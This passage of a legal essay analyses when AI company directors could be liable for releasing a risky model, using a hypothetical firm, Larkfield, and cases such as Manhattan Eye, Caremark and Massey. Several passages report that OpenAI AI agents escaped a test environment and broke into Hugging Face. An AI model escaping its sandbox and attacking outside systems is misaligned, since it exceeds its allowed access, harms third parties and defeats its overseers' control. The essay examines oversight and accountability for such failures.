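Suppose Larkfield's chief executive had read a news story about Brannock's launch and told the board that the model's protections were weak. Suppose also that nobody at Larkfield had tried the model and no director had asked how the chief executive knew. The minutes would be the same, but the directors would have had almost no basis for what they said about Brannock.

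A New York court once rejected a hospital board's claim that it had to sell, a claim the board had done little to check. Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a charity, was one of the leading specialist teaching hospitals in the United States, but its draft budgets for 1999 forecast losses of between $3.4 million and $6.4 million. In January 1999 a cancer hospital offered to buy the whole site. The directors voted in February to sell, and in May they accepted $41 million from the cancer hospital and a property developer. They argued that the hospital could no longer survive on its own, and they planned to close it and spend the money on clinics in poorer parts of the city.

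Under New York law, a charity that wants to sell nearly all its assets must convince a judge that the terms are fair and that the sale will promote its purposes. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (Fried, 1999), the state attorney general opposed such a sale, and the judge refused to approve it after thirteen days of evidence.

The directors had accepted their financial adviser's view that the hospital was worthless apart from its land. But two organisations wanted to keep it open. Continuum, a hospital group, offered to cover all the hospital's losses for five years and invest $10 million, later raised to $15 million. Lenox Hill Hospital offered at least $3 million a year for ten years. The adviser gave the board misleading accounts of both offers and left out Continuum's five-year guarantee. The adviser would also earn 1% of the price of any sale, or about $410,000 on a $41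 million sale, and two directors did not know this fee depended on a sale.

The board also commissioned no study of the clinics until the state health department asked for a business plan, and then it hired consultants to support the idea rather than to judge it. Fried concluded that the directors had decided to sell before they worked out a new mission. He wrote that a charity's directors have a duty to be faithful to its purpose, so turning away from its central mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort". Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH’s charitable mission* (2000) reported that the hospital then had to consider all offers from about half a dozen interested parties and choose the one that best reflected its mission.

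The directors lost largely because they had not found out whether such a drastic step was necessary. Becker's ASC's *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties in the Context of Evaluating Strategic Alternatives* points out that the court, unlike courts in several similar cases, did not criticise them for self-dealing or for missing the highest bid. A claimant would say that Larkfield's directors also failed to find out whether their decision was necessary, because they apparently never considered releasing the model to vetted customers only.

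But this kind of claim is fairly weak against a company like Larkfield. It is strong against a charity that needs a court's approval, and the hospital needed a judge's permission and had to prove its own case. Larkfield can release a model without anyone's permission, and the claimant would have to prove gross negligence. In the best-known Delaware example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. Larkfield's directors knew a good deal about their own model, so a judge might think them careless about Brannock but well enough informed overall. Even if they lost, the usual charter protection would probably spare them from paying damages.

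Directors may have a little more reason to test rivals' products in this industry than in most. Altman described the rivalry between AI developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If directors can't see what a rival is planning, they have more reason to test the model it already sells.

### If the real reason was money

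Suppose Larkfield's chief executive emailed the company's lawyers before the meeting, saying that the company would miss its sales target without the launch and asking them to write something about Brannock. If a claimant obtained that email, the reason recorded in the minutes would look like a pretext.

The email alone would not make the directors lose. A PBC's directors may consider shareholders' financial interests, so Larkfield's board could have said openly that it was releasing the model for the revenue. Instead, the chief executive invented a reason. That would make a judge less willing to presume good faith, and the judge would want to know whether the other directors had believed the invented reason or helped to write it.

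Claimants can often show pretext by pointing out that the stated reason first appeared after the decision it is meant to justify. The directors of Manhattan Eye said that the hospital was returning to its original mission of serving the poor. But that plan first appears in the minutes two months after the vote to sell, in a discussion of a newspaper article about the sale. If Larkfield had fixed its launch date before anyone there had heard of Brannock's model, a claimant would likewise argue that the competitive reason came after the decision.

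Public promises can also increase a company's legal risk if its mission defence is a pretext. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not give in to business pressure. If internal records later showed that Anthropic had timed a risky release to suit its quarterly results, shareholders who lost money might accuse it of misleading them. Courts often dismiss general assurances as too vague to mislead anyone, though this one is fairly definite.

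Directors may also have something to gain personally. NPR reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. Under section 365, owning shares in a PBC does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would in an ordinary company. It usually would not, because a director who owns shares gains when the other shareholders do. That reasoning is weaker in a PBC, where directors must balance shareholders' money against two other interests. But if owning shares disqualified a director, few founders could vote on anything important.

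A claimant therefore needs to show that directors had a benefit that other shareholders do not share. Suppose four of Larkfield's seven directors would receive a bonus only if the model went on sale by the end of March. Because a majority would have a conflict of interest, the board would lose the business judgment rule's presumption. If only one of the five directors who voted for the release had such a bonus, the vote would still have been four to two without that director, and the presumption would probably survive.

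A board that uses competition as an excuse, as Larkfield's directors do, may also help its opponents show a motive for wrongdoing. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to users, including children. In its complaint, the state attributes this harm to an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. Florida has not yet proved its claims, which concern consumer protection and negligence rather than OpenAI's mission.

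A claim based on a clear personal conflict is one of the strongest a shareholder can bring in Delaware, but a careful board can avoid the conflict by not paying bonuses like these. Pretext is common enough to be worth looking for, but hard to prove. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited shareholders' inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers. The chief executive's email would therefore probably come out only if the lawsuit survived a motion to dismiss or an employee disclosed it.

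### If the warnings never reached the board

In the original case, the head of safety advised the directors to wait. Suppose instead that executives released the model themselves, and that the board had no safety committee and had not discussed any safety test results in the past year.

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to monitor their company, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. The claimant has to show bad faith, not just poor monitoring. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest kind of claim to win in company law.

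*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim can at least survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. Tests had repeatedly found contamination in its factories, but managers did not pass the results to the board, which had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because the directors seemed to have made no effort to monitor the company's most important risk. A similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX ended in 2021 with a $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid.

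Like Blue Bell, an AI developer that sells dangerous models has one risk that matters more than the rest. The necessity argument would also be of little use to Larkfield's directors in this version of the case, because they cannot say they judged the release necessary if they never considered it.

However, a company can defend itself fairly easily by setting up a safety committee that reports regularly. The duty also does not require directors to agree with the warnings they receive. In the original case, the directors heard the head of safety and voted the other way, which looks like a decision rather than a failure to monitor. Most successful *Caremark* claims involve companies that broke laws, such as food safety rules, because courts do not want to punish directors for taking ordinary business risks.

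Events at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the kind of evidence a claimant would look for. In July, a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber tests three days later. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board and can halt a release, knew about these earlier problems.

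A claimant would ask what the committee had done if it knew, or why staff had no way of telling it if it did not. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested a delay to a model and caused other delays by asking for more information. This is good evidence that the committee monitors the company, and would make bad faith hard to prove.

### If the promise had legal force

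Larkfield's directors knew that they were breaking the company's framework. If the promise of a filter was in a framework that California law required Larkfield to follow, they would have knowingly broken the law as well.

Breaking the law would badly damage the directors' defence. In 2010 an explosion in a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people, and shareholders accused the directors of letting managers flout mine safety laws. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), the judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors may not run a company illegally even if they expect this to be more profitable. Strine was writing about profit, but the rule exists because Delaware permits companies to pursue only lawful business, so it would probably also apply to a board that broke the law to benefit humanity.

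Criminal law has a defence called necessity, which sometimes excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent something worse. It generally requires an immediate emergency and no lawful alternative, and Larkfield could lawfully have waited.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives some of these promises legal force. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A large developer that does not follow the framework it published under the law can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

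The maximum penalty for one violation is small for a company of Larkfield's size. If its new model brought in $10 million a day, Larkfield would recover the penalty in less than two and a half hours. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, which would have been a full day's sales. But directors may not choose to break the law and pay the penalty. If they knowingly break the law, they lose the business judgment rule's protection and the charter's protection against damages, whatever the size of the fine. The 2% ownership requirement in section 367 probably would not apply to a shareholder who sued them for this, because the suit would not be about the duty to balance.

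SB 53 may also make the duty to monitor easier to enforce, because it turns some safety failures into breaches of the law. It protects employees who report to the attorney general when they reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously within the company.

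New York and Illinois will add to this from 1 January 2027. New York's law will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, and a first violation could cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If an auditor tells a board that the company is not following its framework, the directors will find it hard to argue that the next breach was accidental.

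The weakness of these claims is that companies write the promises themselves. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". If it broke the policy but followed those frameworks, it would not owe SB 53's penalty for failing to follow its framework. The same is true of OpenAI's two frameworks, so a claimant has to find the broken promise in the document that the penalty covers. The 10²⁶ threshold may leave another gap, because a developer could train a dangerous model with less computing power.

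A company can also change its framework before it acts, although SB 53 requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. If a board has knowingly broken a framework that the law covers, a claim based on that breach is probably the strongest available against an ordinary PBC, but that claim does not help when the broken promise was voluntary.

### If only the mission could count

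OpenAI Group's directors work under a stricter rule than Larkfield's: on safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission. The October 2025 terms with the California Attorney General put this rule in the company's charter and bar directors from considering shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest" on those issues. Delaware imposed the same condition, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

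Suppose Larkfield's charter had this rule, and the directors recorded in the minutes that the release was worth the risk because it would bring in $900 million. They would have breached the charter, because the rule does not let them weigh risk against benefit.

If the minutes recorded only the argument that a less careful rival would otherwise control a dangerous technology, the directors would have followed the rule, because that argument is about what is good for humanity. The rule does not require the argument to be correct. The attorneys general barred one reason for taking risks but did not limit how much risk directors may take for a permitted reason.

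Larkfield's real minutes fall between these two. According to the minutes, waiting would give Brannock customers, money and influence. The directors could argue that they cared about money only because it pays for safety research and gives a careful company more say over the industry. One test is whether they would still have released the model if Larkfield had expected no profit from it. If Brannock's lead was really so dangerous, they should have been willing to sell the model at cost.

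The terms also require OpenAI Group to use the principles in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to carry out the mission. A claimant could quote the Charter's warning about a race, though the directors could quote its line about staying at the cutting edge. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. If a court read the mission this way, a claimant could challenge OpenAI's conduct without proving that humanity was worse off.

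The Safety and Security Committee's powers offer a simpler basis for a claim. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it, and the terms promise it an effective right of approval over OpenAI Group's safety and security decisions. If executives released a risky model without asking the committee, a claimant could prove this from a few documents. However, Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. If OpenAI treated a launch date as a purely commercial matter, it could argue that neither the committee's right nor the mission-only rule applied. Citing the Hugging Face attack, the campaign rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, but this is not a finding that directors considered profit.

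Members of the public cannot enforce a PBC's mission, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. When OpenAI restructured, Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as Not For Private Gain noted. The California terms send disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. A claim against OpenAI would therefore be strong if it were based on evidence that revenue decided a safety question, but still weak if it argued only that the directors were wrong about their rivals.

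### What a court could do about it

Even a successful claimant may not get the most useful remedy. The possibilities in Larkfield's case are quite different:

| Remedy | Who could seek it | What it could achieve | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Shareholders or an attorney general | Take the model off sale until the filter is ready | May come too late, and cannot undo what users have learned |
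| Change of directors | Whoever elects them, or sometimes a court | Replace the five who voted for the release | Their successors may agree with them |
| Penalties and surrender of profits | Usually an attorney general | Make the breach unprofitable | Penalties alone may be small |
| Disclosure | Shareholders, attorneys general and other claimants | Reveal why the directors acted | Does not stop the release |

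An injunction works best before the harm is done. Manhattan Eye planned to close first and ask for approval later. Fried refused while the hospital was still open, and observed that a court could hardly have restored it after it closed. A court gets less warning of an AI release. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general 21 days before its nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, but the terms don't require notice before the company releases a model.

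Changing the directors may not require a court, but it could be awkward at both companies. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors would be removing themselves. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who had released a dangerous model, but if the founders had supported the release, the trustees would risk having the trust dissolved. NPR reports that the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and have the support of a majority of shareholder votes.

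On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims against both the Foundation and OpenAI Group under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those profits could far exceed SB 53's penalties.

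Bonta's nuisance case is mainly about the danger OpenAI created, so he doesn't have to prove that its directors betrayed humanity or what would have happened if a rival had led. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be a fair complaint about which company Bonta chose to sue, but a danger to the public is still a danger when other companies create it too.

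Florida's lawsuit likewise seeks an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). An attorney general who wants to change a company's behaviour may find cases like these more practical than a mission-breach claim. They can leave the company's directors in place and its reading of its mission unchallenged.

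### Why a losing claim can still matter

Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late, but the public learned about the delays that Kolter's committee had requested when Kolter answered questions under oath at the trial. His evidence happened to help OpenAI, which gives a well-run company less reason to worry about such questions than a badly run one.

Manhattan Eye shows how much a board's official record can leave out. In December 1998, twenty doctors told the directors what they thought was wrong with the hospital. The board's secretary, a corporate lawyer, reduced this to one page of minutes without specifying their concerns. He later testified that a corporate lawyer keeps a board's minutes "sanitized". The hospital produced 26 single-spaced pages of notes after a court order.

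A claimant can sometimes get documents without a trial. A shareholder in a Delaware company can inspect some of its records after showing a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which is much easier than proving it. Some large investors may also care more about a company's conduct than about damages. Before Anthropic sold its shares, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged it to pause the sale until it resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. A public pension fund could easily own the $2 million of shares that section 367 requires.

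Directors will adapt to this pressure, and some will just hire lawyers to write better minutes. A sentence about rivals is easy to add. But the more specific a board's reasons are, the easier they are to check later. If Larkfield's minutes record that the filter needs four months, a claimant can find out in July whether the company has switched it on. If Brannock strengthens its own protections in May, Larkfield's directors will need a new reason to keep selling a model without a filter. If they give the same reason for their next release, the claimant can ask what they did in the meantime to avoid needing that reason again.
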